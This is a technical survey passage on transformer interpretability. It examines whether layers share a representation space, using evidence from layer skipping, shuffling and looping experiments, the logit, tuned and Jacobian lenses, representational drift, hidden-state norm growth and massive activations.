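Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different operations in it, and that the first and last few layers do not share it. As further support, they measured the cosine similarity between hidden states from different layers (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). In the 40-layer Llama 2, the first layer formed one group, the next three another, and nearly all the rest a third, while the last one or two stood apart. A large offset shared by many layers could produce such groups by itself. Sun and colleagues rely more on the match between these groups and the layers that can be skipped with little harm.

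Tolerance to skipping has a duller explanation, however. If layer 5 changes the stream by only a few per cent, layer 6 receives nearly the same vector with or without it and would cope whatever code the two layers used. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B are indeed small relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. Skipping a layer there had little effect on what later layers computed. (It did affect the model's output, so these layers are not idle.)

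The shuffling results are harder to explain this way. A shuffled layer receives a stream that lacks updates from some layers that normally precede it and includes updates from some that normally follow it. If the layer could not read this stream, its update would be noise, and adding noise should do more harm than adding nothing. But shuffling layers did less harm than skipping them, so on balance their updates must still have been useful.

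The copying test shows that the middle of the model does not tolerate just any update. The copies of the centre layer start from a state much like the one that layer normally receives, but they keep adding similar updates. Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states then moved away from one another and that their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Skipping the same layers did far less harm than replacing them with copies.

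The averaging test is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten layers read the same input and we average their outputs, each layer contributes only a tenth of its normal update, so the result is close to skipping all ten. This would also explain why feeding the average back through the layers helps, and why Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

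Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, ran a better version, in which layers work in parallel and contribute their full updates. For two neighbours, the normal result and the parallel one are

normal: x + u₁(x) + u₂(x + u₁(x))

parallel: x + u₁(x) + u₂(x)

so the only thing missing is the second layer's chance to see what the first one added. They measured perplexity on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average, so lower is better. The intact model scored 6.2. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised this to 9.1, and running layers 17 to 27 all in parallel raised it to 9.3. Removing layers, or merging them by averaging their weights, did more damage.

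An increase from 6.2 to 9.1 is nearly half, so the order of these layers clearly matters. Sun and colleagues found the steepest losses in mathematics and abstract reasoning. In one example, the averaged version of Llama 2 correctly set up a shopping problem by multiplying each price by three, but it got every product wrong, giving 142 for 42 × 3. One would expect such errors if a later layer uses an intermediate result from an earlier one, which would require the layers to run in sequence even if they share a space.

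### The same tests on GPT-2

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and the damage was worst in the earliest and latest layers. In the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, as in Llama 2. Lad and colleagues suggest that the model computes its predictions along several overlapping paths and can work without one of them. That would help explain why deletion does so little harm, but it doesn't by itself explain why swapping does even less.

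Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium by overwriting one layer's weights with the other's. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay exactly the same and grows as they change. Counting layers from 0, the best pair was 4 and 5, at 0.036, and nine of the ten best pairs lay within layers 4 to 8. For layers 0 and 1 the divergence was 2.60, about seventy times as large. (The paper's figures for the last layer conflict with one another.)

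Huang and colleagues' classifier, also tested on GPT-2 medium, identified a state's layer with 83% accuracy. So the hidden states of the model's middle layers lie in different regions, but layer 5's weights can process the state meant for layer 4 with little effect on the output. Similarly, the offset in Cloud A made the layers easy to tell apart without affecting a reader that used the other coordinate.

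Garcia also distinguishes two tests. Overwriting a layer tests whether another layer can do the same job, while exchanging two layers keeps both jobs and changes only their order. In every model Garcia tried, exchange changed the predictions no more than overwriting did. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the two tests gave different results about which layers could be safely removed, and removing the layers chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage. Exchange is more relevant to whether layers share a space, because layers that do different jobs can still encode information the same way.

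### Looping through the middle of newer models

Repeating a block of layers feeds the block's output back into its first layer, which normally receives the state from before the block. If the model still works, that layer can use states from both depths.

In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, the blogger dnhkng reports that running seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B twice, without changing any weights, took the model to first place on a public leaderboard. A follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, scanned the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B and again found that repeating blocks in the middle helped, while repeating blocks at either end hurt. dnhkng argues that repeating a block works where its outputs resemble its inputs. The gains may be somewhat inflated, since dnhkng picked the winners from 397 configurations using the same questions that scored them.

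Controlled studies find smaller gains or none. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added a loop to Qwen3-8B without training, which raised the number of layer passes from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on one set of mathematics problems and from 76.0% to 76.6% on another, but neither gain was statistically significant. The result still supports a shared space, because accuracy did not fall when layers processed states from the wrong depth.

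Looping does often hurt, but this need not mean that the layers can't read the states. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, argue that a plain loop overshoots. If g stands for the block, running it twice applies two full updates, when the layers after the block expect one. They take two half-steps instead, each of the form

x ← x + ½(g(x) − x)

On Qwen3-1.7B, looping four middle layers with half-steps raised the average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Looping twelve layers lowered it by 0.63 points, and looping all 28 lowered it from about 55.5 to 27.8. The first layer evidently can't use a state that is already halfway to the final one, although a layer near the start of the middle can handle a good deal of material from later layers.

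The middle layers of Qwen3-8B have fairly sharp boundaries. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped and repeated every possible block of layers. Accuracy collapsed whenever a block included layers from both sides of layer 6, while skipping layers after layer 25 did little harm. The best block to repeat was layers 18 to 22. They also compared the token predictions read from each layer's state and again found boundaries at layers 6 and 25, which links how the layers function to what their states encode.

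Westerhoff and colleagues also searched six models for the best way to skip or repeat layers on each question. Repeating worked better than skipping, and combining them worked better still. This is weaker evidence, because the search checks variants against the right answer and can try many until one happens to produce it. Undoing a single change in a successful variant usually brought the error back. A similar search in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) almost never dropped the earliest layers and dropped middle layers most often.

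### How far the shared space extends

The first layer is the clearest exception. Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model that Lad and colleagues tested. They regard this layer as an extension of the embedding that converts the token's vector from the coordinates of the embedding table to those of the residual stream. If so, the additive argument fails at the first layer, even though that layer adds its output to its input as every other layer does. This supports Hewitt's point that the architecture alone can't establish whether layers share a space.

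In Sun and colleagues' tests, Pythia was less robust than Llama 2 or Mistral to changes in its middle layers, especially changes of order. Ordinary training never requires a layer to work in more than one position. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose layers must do so, because the model chooses their order as it runs. It performs about as well as conventional designs, so a transformer can learn layers that work in many orders. This is not evidence that transformers trained in the usual way have learned such layers.

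Even among the middle layers, a layer can make good use of a state from one or two steps away, but less use of one from ten steps away. Calvo González and colleagues ran layers 4 to 29 of Llama 2 in parallel pairs of neighbours, which cut the model's depth from 32 steps to 19. This gave a perplexity of 9.1, the same as shuffling only layers 15 to 25. Groups of three did worse than pairs. In GPT-2 medium, Garcia found that the cluster of similar layers extends from layer 3 to layer 12, but that the differences gradually increase away from its core.

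## The case that layers share a space whose coordinates drift

On the drift view, all layers use one space, but the meaning of each direction in it changes gradually. Cloud C is an example if its quarter-turn is spread over twelve layers, each turning the disc by 7.5 degrees. The direction for "plural" then moves a little at each layer and ends up at right angles to where it started. A classifier trained before the first turn is about 96% accurate one layer later, because a turn of θ degrees moves θ/180 of the points across its boundary. Its accuracy falls to 75% after six layers, and after twelve it does no better than chance. At any depth, though, a single matrix that reverses the rotation so far restores 100% accuracy.

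If layers share a space whose coordinates drift, a probe fitted at one layer should work nearly as well at the next and get worse with distance, and a linear map between layers should recover most of the lost accuracy. The probe would already fail at the next layer if every layer had its own coordinates, and it would work at every layer if they all had the same ones.

### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) started from models on which the logit lens fails. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read, rather than one that might come next.

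They also measured a less visible fault, which they call bias. Take the probability that the model's last layer gives to a token v, average it over a large sample of text, and call the result p(v). Let q(v) be the same average for the logit lens at some layer. The bias is the KL divergence between the two averages,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂ (p(v) / q(v))

summed over the vocabulary. A lens can be ignorant without being biased. One that ignored the text and always gave each token its average probability would score zero. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means that the lens's average probability for a token was typically 16 to 32 times too low, weighting tokens by how much probability the model gives them. For comparison, the smallest Pythia model they mention, with 160 million parameters, differs from the 12-billion-parameter one by 0.0068 bits. With a bias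 this large, Belrose and colleagues argue, one can't read the lens's successive guesses as beliefs that respond to evidence, since anyone who knew the bias could predict the changes in advance.

Their repair has two parts. The logit lens in effect replaces all later updates with zero. If those updates are far from zero on average, the unembedding receives something unlike its normal input, so the first part adds a learned constant vector b(l) for each layer. This corrects a difference in mean offset, the kind that separates the layers in Cloud A, and leaves directions alone. The second part multiplies the state by a learned matrix A(l), which can rotate, stretch and mix directions. Together they give the tuned lens:

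tuned lens(h(l)) = U · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Belrose and colleagues call A(l) and b(l) the layer's translator. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the translator to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output and not the true next word, training doesn't reward the translator for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned. Each matrix starts as the identity, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took under an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

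The unembedding stays fixed too, which limits what the translator can do. For GPT-2 small, each layer's new unembedding would contain about 65 times as many numbers as its A and b. When Belrose and colleagues tried learning new unembeddings, training took considerably longer and often ended with worse predictions.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. This doesn't yet show that coordinates drift, because the constant b could account for most of the improvement. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* separates the effect of the matrix from that of the constant. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and the directions that the two lenses used for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Once the researchers removed the constant,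 the two lenses gave almost the same output. So at those depths, the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant, which is the same for every text and reflects how common each word is. Correcting for word frequency was enough to outperform the logit lens, which had several bits of bias.

A matrix near the identity does not prove that early and late coordinates agree, either. If an early state contains little that predicts the next token, training can leave the matrix close to the identity simply because it started there.

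### Drifting covariances

Belrose and colleagues added the matrix because of what they saw in the covariances of hidden states. To compare the covariance tables A and B of two layers, they used the Frobenius cosine similarity,

similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. It is the ordinary cosine similarity of the two tables, each written out as one long vector. If all the states at a layer double in length, every entry of its covariance grows fourfold and the similarity stays the same.

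A few very large coordinates can make this number almost meaningless. Suppose an early layer has 1,001 coordinates, one with a variance of 10,000 and the rest with a variance of 1. If a later layer differs only in that the large coordinate's variance has fallen to 1, the similarity is only 0.03. Now suppose the large coordinate has a variance of 10,000 in both layers, but the early layer otherwise varies only along 500 of the remaining coordinates and the later layer only along the other 500. The similarity is then above 0.9999, although the large coordinate is the only one along which both layers vary.

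Something like this happened in Pythia 12B, where two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariances from then on. After removing these two, Belrose and colleagues found that the similarity between layers fell smoothly the farther apart they were, a pattern they call representational drift. They also found that the last layer's covariance often differs sharply from those before it. This matters for the logit lens, which treats every state as if it came from the last layer.

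The covariance measures the spread of a layer's states, which is related to their coordinates but distinct from them. Cloud A correctly scores 1, and Cloud B scores 0. But Cloud C also scores 1, even though plural and tense have swapped directions. The score can also fall when no direction has changed its meaning. If a layer writes a lot of new information along a direction that previously had little variance, the covariance changes even though everything already in the stream stays where it was.

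### Using one layer's translator on another

In a more direct test, similar to moving the plural classifier between layers, Belrose and colleagues applied the translator fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B to the states of another. They measured the transfer penalty, which is how much higher the translator's loss was there than on the layer it was fitted to. The penalties were quite low overall and lowest for nearby layers.

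This evidence is much stronger than the tuned lens's accuracy. Belrose and colleagues compare the tuned lens to model stitching, in which researchers attach the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Earlier work on stitching found that an affine map between the two is enough to preserve most of the performance, even for independently trained networks. There is no reason to expect such networks to share coordinates. A fitted map could therefore work well even if every layer had its own coordinates, but that view is hard to reconcile with a map that also works on layers it was not fitted to.

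Pairs of layers with more similar covariances had lower transfer penalties, with a rank correlation of −0.78. However, both quantities depend on the distance between the layers, so they would be correlated even without any other connection. The penalty also combines the effects of the translator's matrix and its constant, b. If only the mean offsets changed with depth, the translators would differ only in b, and the penalty would still grow with distance. Transferring only the matrix, while giving each layer its own constant, would separate the two effects.

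Moving a translator from a layer with the two outlier dimensions to a layer without them produced higher penalties than the reverse. A translator fitted where two coordinates are always very large probably depends on them, so its output goes wrong when they are missing.

### Does the model use the same directions?

A lens could make good predictions from information that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the directions that most affect the tuned lens's predictions. For a direction v, they set every state's component along v to its average over the dataset, which removes any information that component carries about the particular text. The influence of v is the average KL divergence between the lens's predictions before and after this change. They searched for the most influential direction, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on.

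They then erased the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model.

Directions with equal influence can still change predictions in different ways, so Belrose and colleagues also compared the changes themselves in Pythia 160M. At each layer, they replaced a hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from an unrelated text. The lens's prediction and the model's prediction changed in more similar ways at later layers, and at every layer the match was better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This is a point in favour of drift, because correcting the coordinates brought the lens's response closer to the model's, but the improvement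 was modest.

### The Jacobian lens

One can also obtain a map from a middle layer to the last without training it to predict anything. The Jacobian lens uses

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the state at layer l and position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The entry in row i and column j gives the average change in the i-th number of a final state for a small change in the j-th number of the middle state. Including later positions means that the lens registers words the model may say further on as well as its next token. Ten prompts instead of the usual thousand were enough to beat the other two lenses on the tests that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets for them.

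A small example shows how a derivative can differ from a trained map. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the text implies a spider and 0 if not, and the second represents the answer "eight". The later layers don't change the first coordinate, and they set the second to 1 whenever the first is above one half. A linear map trained to reproduce the final state sends "spider" to both "spider" and "eight", because the two always occur together in the final state. The averaged derivative sends "spider" only to itself, because changing the first coordinate slightly from 0 or 1 does not cross the threshold.

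The trained map in this example has done more than change coordinates, because it has also drawn a conclusion that the model had not yet reached. The tuned lens appears to do this in practice. On a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's production models, answers by first identifying Mars and then its colour, the Jacobian lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order as depth increases. The tuned lens shows "red" from about 38% of the way through the model. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step of this kind, the ranking of the lenses was nearly the reverse of their ranking as predictors:

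| Lens | Map to the last layer | Predicting the model's next token | Finding unspoken intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | none | better than Jacobian at most depths | second |
| Tuned | trained to match the model's output | best | worst |
| Jacobian | averaged derivative | worst at most depths | best |

The benefit of correcting for coordinate drift varies. The Jacobian lens was well ahead of the logit lens on most of the six sets, but only slightly ahead on two. *J-Space* also compared the lenses on a single prompt, "the animal that spins webs has", using Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

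The angle between the two lenses' directions for the same token gives a direct estimate of drift. In Sonnet 4.5, the directions were nearly perpendicular in the first third of the model. Their cosine similarity rose to around 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, between about 38% and 58% of the depth, and approached 1 in the last few layers. This pattern is consistent with a gradual turn towards the output coordinates. However, the Jacobian lens's directions in the first third are all squeezed into a small subspace, so the near-right angles there may reflect the lens more than how the model encodes words.

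### Three bands of layers

The drift may not be perfectly smooth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the model into three bands. The middle band runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers and contains readable concepts that are neither the input nor the next word. Before this band the readings have little meaning, and after it they turn into the model's next token. The paper cautions that it sampled only 25 layers, which makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the transition is more gradual in some models.

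The boundaries between these bands mark some change other than rotation, so the bands are not three coordinate systems. The main comparison between layers uses centred kernel alignment, which measures whether the directions for different tokens have the same similarities to one another at both layers. Like a comparison of neighbours, it ignores rotation, so it could not detect the drift in the rotating disc.

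The paper also tests how strongly the next layer responds to the lens's directions. It feeds each direction, as a unit vector, to the next MLP and divides the length of the output by the typical length for random directions. This ratio was near 1 before the middle band, rose to about 10 within it and fell again at the end. For the directions in which individual MLP neurons write, it stayed near 1 throughout. The measure is approximate, because in normal use an MLP receives such a direction mixed with everything else in the stream, but it suggests that the model's weights amplify the lens's directions more than random ones. To test drift, one would also have to feed an MLP the directions from a distant layer and see whether the response is weaker.

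Swapping the lens's directions for two concepts can redirect the model's answer, so the model uses some of these directions. Such swaps produced the answer for the new country in 42 of 48 tests with facts about countries, but succeeded in none of 48 tests with relations between numbers. The directions active at any one time account for at most about 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what random directions would explain. We can therefore learn little from the lens about whether the coordinates of the remaining information drift.

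### The test on GPT-2

The coordinates may drift unusually little in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues note that the plain logit lens works reasonably well on it, and the failed replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, from September 2026, also suggests little drift. That test used 60 prompts and checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the small model, the logit lens's median rank for the predicted token was never worse than 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands at early layers.

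The Jacobian lens also came last at predicting the next token in Anthropic's own comparison, but it isn't meant for that task. A second test, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, was closer to its purpose because it scored tokens up to five places ahead. The lens still lost, by a factor of several thousand in probability. Neither test measured how well the lens finds intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, which is where the method does best.

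The first fit used only 30 sequences. Increasing this to 150 changed little, and since ten prompts sufficed on Sonnet 4.5, sample size is probably not the whole explanation. Excluding the first 32 positions of each sequence from the fit helped much more, improving the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did much better.

Some of the logit lens's success came from the constant term at the end of both lenses, which gives common tokens higher scores. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910. The Jacobian lens also got worse, and still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The result is evidence that the Jacobian correction does not help on GPT-2, but the logit lens's early readings are weaker evidence for shared coordinates than a median rank of 43 suggests.

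### Rotation within single layers

A map from a middle layer to the last combines the effects of every layer in between. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Using 1,000 text samples, they computed how each layer's output responds to a small change in its input:

∂h(l+1) / ∂h(l) = I + R

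The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, and R from the layer's own update.

They conclude that rotation dominates in the early layers and that the late layers are nearly symmetric. A symmetric matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips space along fixed perpendicular axes. To measure how close a layer is to symmetric, they computed the overlap between the 64 input directions it amplifies most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

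The late layers look symmetric because of the skip connection. Their own updates make up a smaller part of the total, which agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found about update sizes in a larger Llama. For R alone, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The results therefore only appear to show drift that is fast at the start and slow at the end. Such drift would explain why the logit lens works best in late layers.

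A low overlap can also occur without rotation. Consider a layer that turns (x, y) into (x, y + 10x). Its strongest input direction is close to x and its strongest output direction is close to y, so the two are almost perpendicular and their overlap is about 0.04, the same as for Llama's layer 2. Yet the layer adds new information to y without changing x, so anything that reads x works as well as before.

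Fernando and Guitchounts also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues of these matrices come in complex pairs. Each pair corresponds to a plane that the layer rotates while stretching or shrinking it. The high percentage is weak evidence of turning, because a matrix of random numbers with 4,096 dimensions has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which leaves nearly 99% in complex pairs. A complex pair can also correspond to a rotation by a tiny angle.

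Training lowered the overlap in OLMo from 0.95 to 0.65 for the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 for the late ones. A transformer's layers thus start out leaving the residual stream nearly unchanged, and training makes them change it more, with a larger effect in the middle than at the end.

If each layer mainly re-encoded the previous layer's output, the strongest output directions of one layer should match the strongest input directions of the next. In Llama this match was 0.016, no better than chance, and in trained OLMo it was 0.032. This counts against the idea that layers pass information along a chain, re-encoding it at each step. However, all these figures are limited because Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token with no context, which leaves the part of attention that brings in information from other tokens out of their matrices.

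Multiplying the matrices of all the layers shows how a small change at the start affects the end. The effective rank of this product measures how concentrated those effects are, and in Llama it was about 7. Fernando and Guitchounts infer that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive. This overstates the loss, because the effective rank would also be about 7 if a model amplified seven directions a thousandfold and passed all the others on at full strength.

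### Whether the model makes the translation

A working translator shows that a state contains the information and that a linear map can recover it, but the model may never apply such a map. In the earlier example, a layer writes 10x to y. If the unembedding reads only y, a translator trained on the earlier states will learn to send x to y, just as it would if the model had rotated x into y. But x never changed its meaning in this model, so a classifier that read x would work at every layer. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires a classifier trained to detect a fixed property, such as plural, at one layer and tested at the others. The transfer penalties do not distinguish them, because they measure only how well a translator predicts the model's next token.

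If the drift were only a linear change of coordinates, undoing it should make the layers look alike. Lawson and colleagues tried to undo it by applying the tuned lens's corrections before fitting their shared dictionary, but the entries active for a single token still changed from layer to layer.

Some of the change between layers is nonlinear. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that replaced the input embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [blend]". The proportions varied from all of one country to all of the other. In early layers, the hidden state moved between its two endpoints roughly in step with the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near one endpoint and then switched abruptly to the other. An affine map turns equal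 steps into equal steps, so no affine map could convert the early states into the later ones. Blended countries are unusual inputs, but the measurement does not depend on any lens, and the switch appears at the depth where the middle band begins.

The best linear approximation may also depend on the text, because the derivative varies with the prompt and the position. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) therefore sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster rather than across the whole layer, and combines the eight maps with learned weights.

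## How much of the separation comes from vector length and shared offsets

Doubling all the hidden states at one layer, or adding the same vector to each of them, leaves the layer's span unchanged, but either change can move that layer's points away from the others in a plot and make them easy for a classifier to recognise. In most transformers, the length and mean offset of hidden states both change a lot with depth, so we have to account for both before treating separate clusters as evidence about spans or coordinates.

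### How fast hidden states grow

In GPT-2 XL, the typical hidden state gets about 4.5% longer at each layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those 36 steps, its length grows by a factor of 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9. Variance scales with squared length, so it grows about 24-fold.

Growth over a whole model can be much larger. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, report that the average length in GPT-2 rises more than a hundredfold. In Llama 3.2 1B, it rises from 9.26 to 941.86, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). (The paper calls the last measuring point layer 31. The model has only 16 layers, so the count probably treats attention and MLP steps separately.)

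Some growth follows from addition alone. For a state h and an update u,

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

If an update is perpendicular to the current state, their dot product is zero and adding the update makes the state longer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that states tend to grow unless the updates systematically oppose what is already in the residual stream.

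But if every layer added an update of the same length in an unrelated direction, the stream's length would grow with the square root of the number of layers. Around layer 41, that is only about 1.2% per layer, much slower than the growth in GPT-2 XL. To lengthen a state by 4.5%, a perpendicular update must be 30% as long as the state, but one in the same direction only needs to be 4.5% as long. GPT-2 XL's updates are too short to produce the observed growth if their directions are unrelated to the stream's, so they must partly point along it.

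Later layers in GPT-2 XL also have weights that produce larger outputs. The weights that determine the size of the attention output grow from layer to layer at about the same rate as the output itself. Given random inputs of a fixed size, the MLPs of layers 30 to 43 produce outputs that grow at that rate too.

One proposed reason is that a layer reads only a normalised copy of the stream. To delete a feature exactly, the layer would have to write the feature's negative at the right size, and it can't determine that size from the normalised copy. Writing new features slightly larger than the old ones is easier, and over many layers the old ones become small relative to the new.

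The first token of a text fits this explanation. Its hidden state gets much longer in the early layers and shrinks again near the end. In the GPT-2 XL measurements, the first token was always the same marker, and it can attend only to itself, so its state is predictable and later layers can learn to cancel it. Some models from the research group EleutherAI fit less well. Their hidden states also shrink across some stretches of layers at ordinary positions, so cancelling can't be as hard as the explanation implies. Csordás and colleagues' finding that many layers in Llama 3.1 70B mostly erase what is already in the hidden state supports the same conclusion.

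### Designs that limit growth

How fast the states grow depends on where the model normalises. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compared three designs in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. With normalisation after each addition, as in the original transformer, the variance of the hidden states stayed roughly constant with depth. In pre-norm models it grew about linearly before training and exponentially after it. The third design, Peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of every attention and MLP step. If each normalised output adds about the same variance β, then

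variance after the step ≈ variance before it + β

and the growth stays close to linear. From layer 5 to layer 41, the variance could then rise at most about eightfold (41/5), compared with 24-fold in GPT-2 XL.

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use Peri-LN. Vector length should therefore separate the layers of Gemma 3 less than those of GPT-2. Other recent designs change the running sum of layer outputs. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe one called Attention Residuals, which replaces the sum with a learned combination of earlier outputs and so keeps the size of the result bounded.

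### What pooling the layers does to the variance

A plot of several layers starts by pooling their hidden states. Suppose there are equally many states from each layer. Let μ(l) be the mean of layer l, C(l) its covariance, and m the mean of all the states together. For a state h from layer l,

h − m = (h − μ(l)) + (μ(l) − m)

The covariance of the pooled states is the average of this vector times its own transpose. Multiplying out gives four terms. The two mixed ones vanish, because within each layer h − μ(l) averages to zero. What remains is

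total covariance = average of C(l) + average of (μ(l) − m)(μ(l) − m)ᵀ

The first part is the spread within layers and the second is the spread of the layer means.

The second part can easily dominate, as it does in cloud A. The points in each layer have a variance of 1/3 along the x-axis. The layer means lie 10 apart, 5 on each side of the overall mean, which adds a variance of 25 along the y-axis. Nearly 99% of the pooled variance is therefore along the y-axis, even though neither layer varies in that direction.

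Growth in vector length also distorts the within-layer variance. Suppose the hidden states in layers 5 to 41 of GPT-2 XL formed clouds of exactly the same shape, each 4.5% larger than the one before. The last ten layers would supply 61% of the within-layer variance and the first ten only 6%, so any method that looks for the directions of greatest variance would mostly describe the late layers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports this problem in GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B. Unless the states were first scaled to unit length, the long late vectors "tend to overpower all other variability".

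### Outlier dimensions and first-token states

A few coordinates can dominate the variance, just as a few layers can. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity of randomly chosen tokens. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, the average similarity was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it. Unrelated words therefore have similar vectors in that layer mainly because they share large values in those three coordinates.

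An outlier dimension has large values at most tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different case, in which the values are far larger but occur at only a few tokens. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a typical number in a hidden state is about 0.2 in size, but the largest averages 2,557 and the next −1,507. These values always occur in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token. Llama 2 7B also has ten outlier dimensions by a standard definition, but they don't include either of these two coordinates.

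*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps write them, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and one or a few late steps cancel them by writing nearly opposite values. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced them when placed first in the text, so they depend mostly on position, not on the word. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of the input to the MLP that writes them controls whether they appear. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they also occur in models that replace some of the attention with a linear version that needs less compute.

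If every ordinary coordinate in Llama 2 7B has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about right for the larger ones, two ordinary tokens are about 45 apart. A first token, with its two huge values, is about 2,968 from any ordinary token, and differences in the other coordinates add only about 0.3 to that distance. If one token in 128 is a first token, the two coordinates with huge values together account for about 98.5% of the total variance, and the larger one alone for about 73%.

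Timkey and van Schijndel compared the distances between random pairs of tokens in GPT-2 small before and after dropping the three coordinates of highest variance. At layer 9, distances computed from the remaining 765 coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the full distances. Their texts were 128 tokens long and they kept the first tokens, which probably explains much of this result.

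### What each correction removes

Researchers have several ways to correct for these effects, and each leaves something behind.

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scale every state to length 1 | Growth of the whole vector | Differences in the direction of the layer means; outlier dimensions |
| Subtract one overall mean from all layers | The offset common to all layers | Every difference between layers |
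| Subtract each layer's own mean | Differences in mean offset | Differences in spread, including outlier dimensions that vary between tokens |
| Standardise each coordinate within each layer | Offsets and differences in the scale of individual coordinates | Correlations between coordinates, and what each direction means |
| Drop outlier coordinates | Their effect on lengths and distances | Offsets and growth in all other coordinates |
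| Leave out first tokens | The most common massive activations | Those at full stops and line breaks |

Timkey and van Schijndel tested some of these corrections by checking how well the similarity between two words' vectors matched human ratings of the words' similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layer of GPT-2, where the outlier dimensions also vary a lot between tokens. Standardising, which subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked best overall. The late layers matched human ratings much worse than the middle layers before standardising but about as well afterwards, so the apparent difference between the layers came largely from a few coordinates.

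Standardising can also hide real differences. If one layer varies mostly along the first coordinate and another mostly along the second, dividing each layer's coordinates by their standard deviations makes the two layers look alike. Standardising is therefore useful for comparing words within a layer but risky for comparing the spans of two layers.

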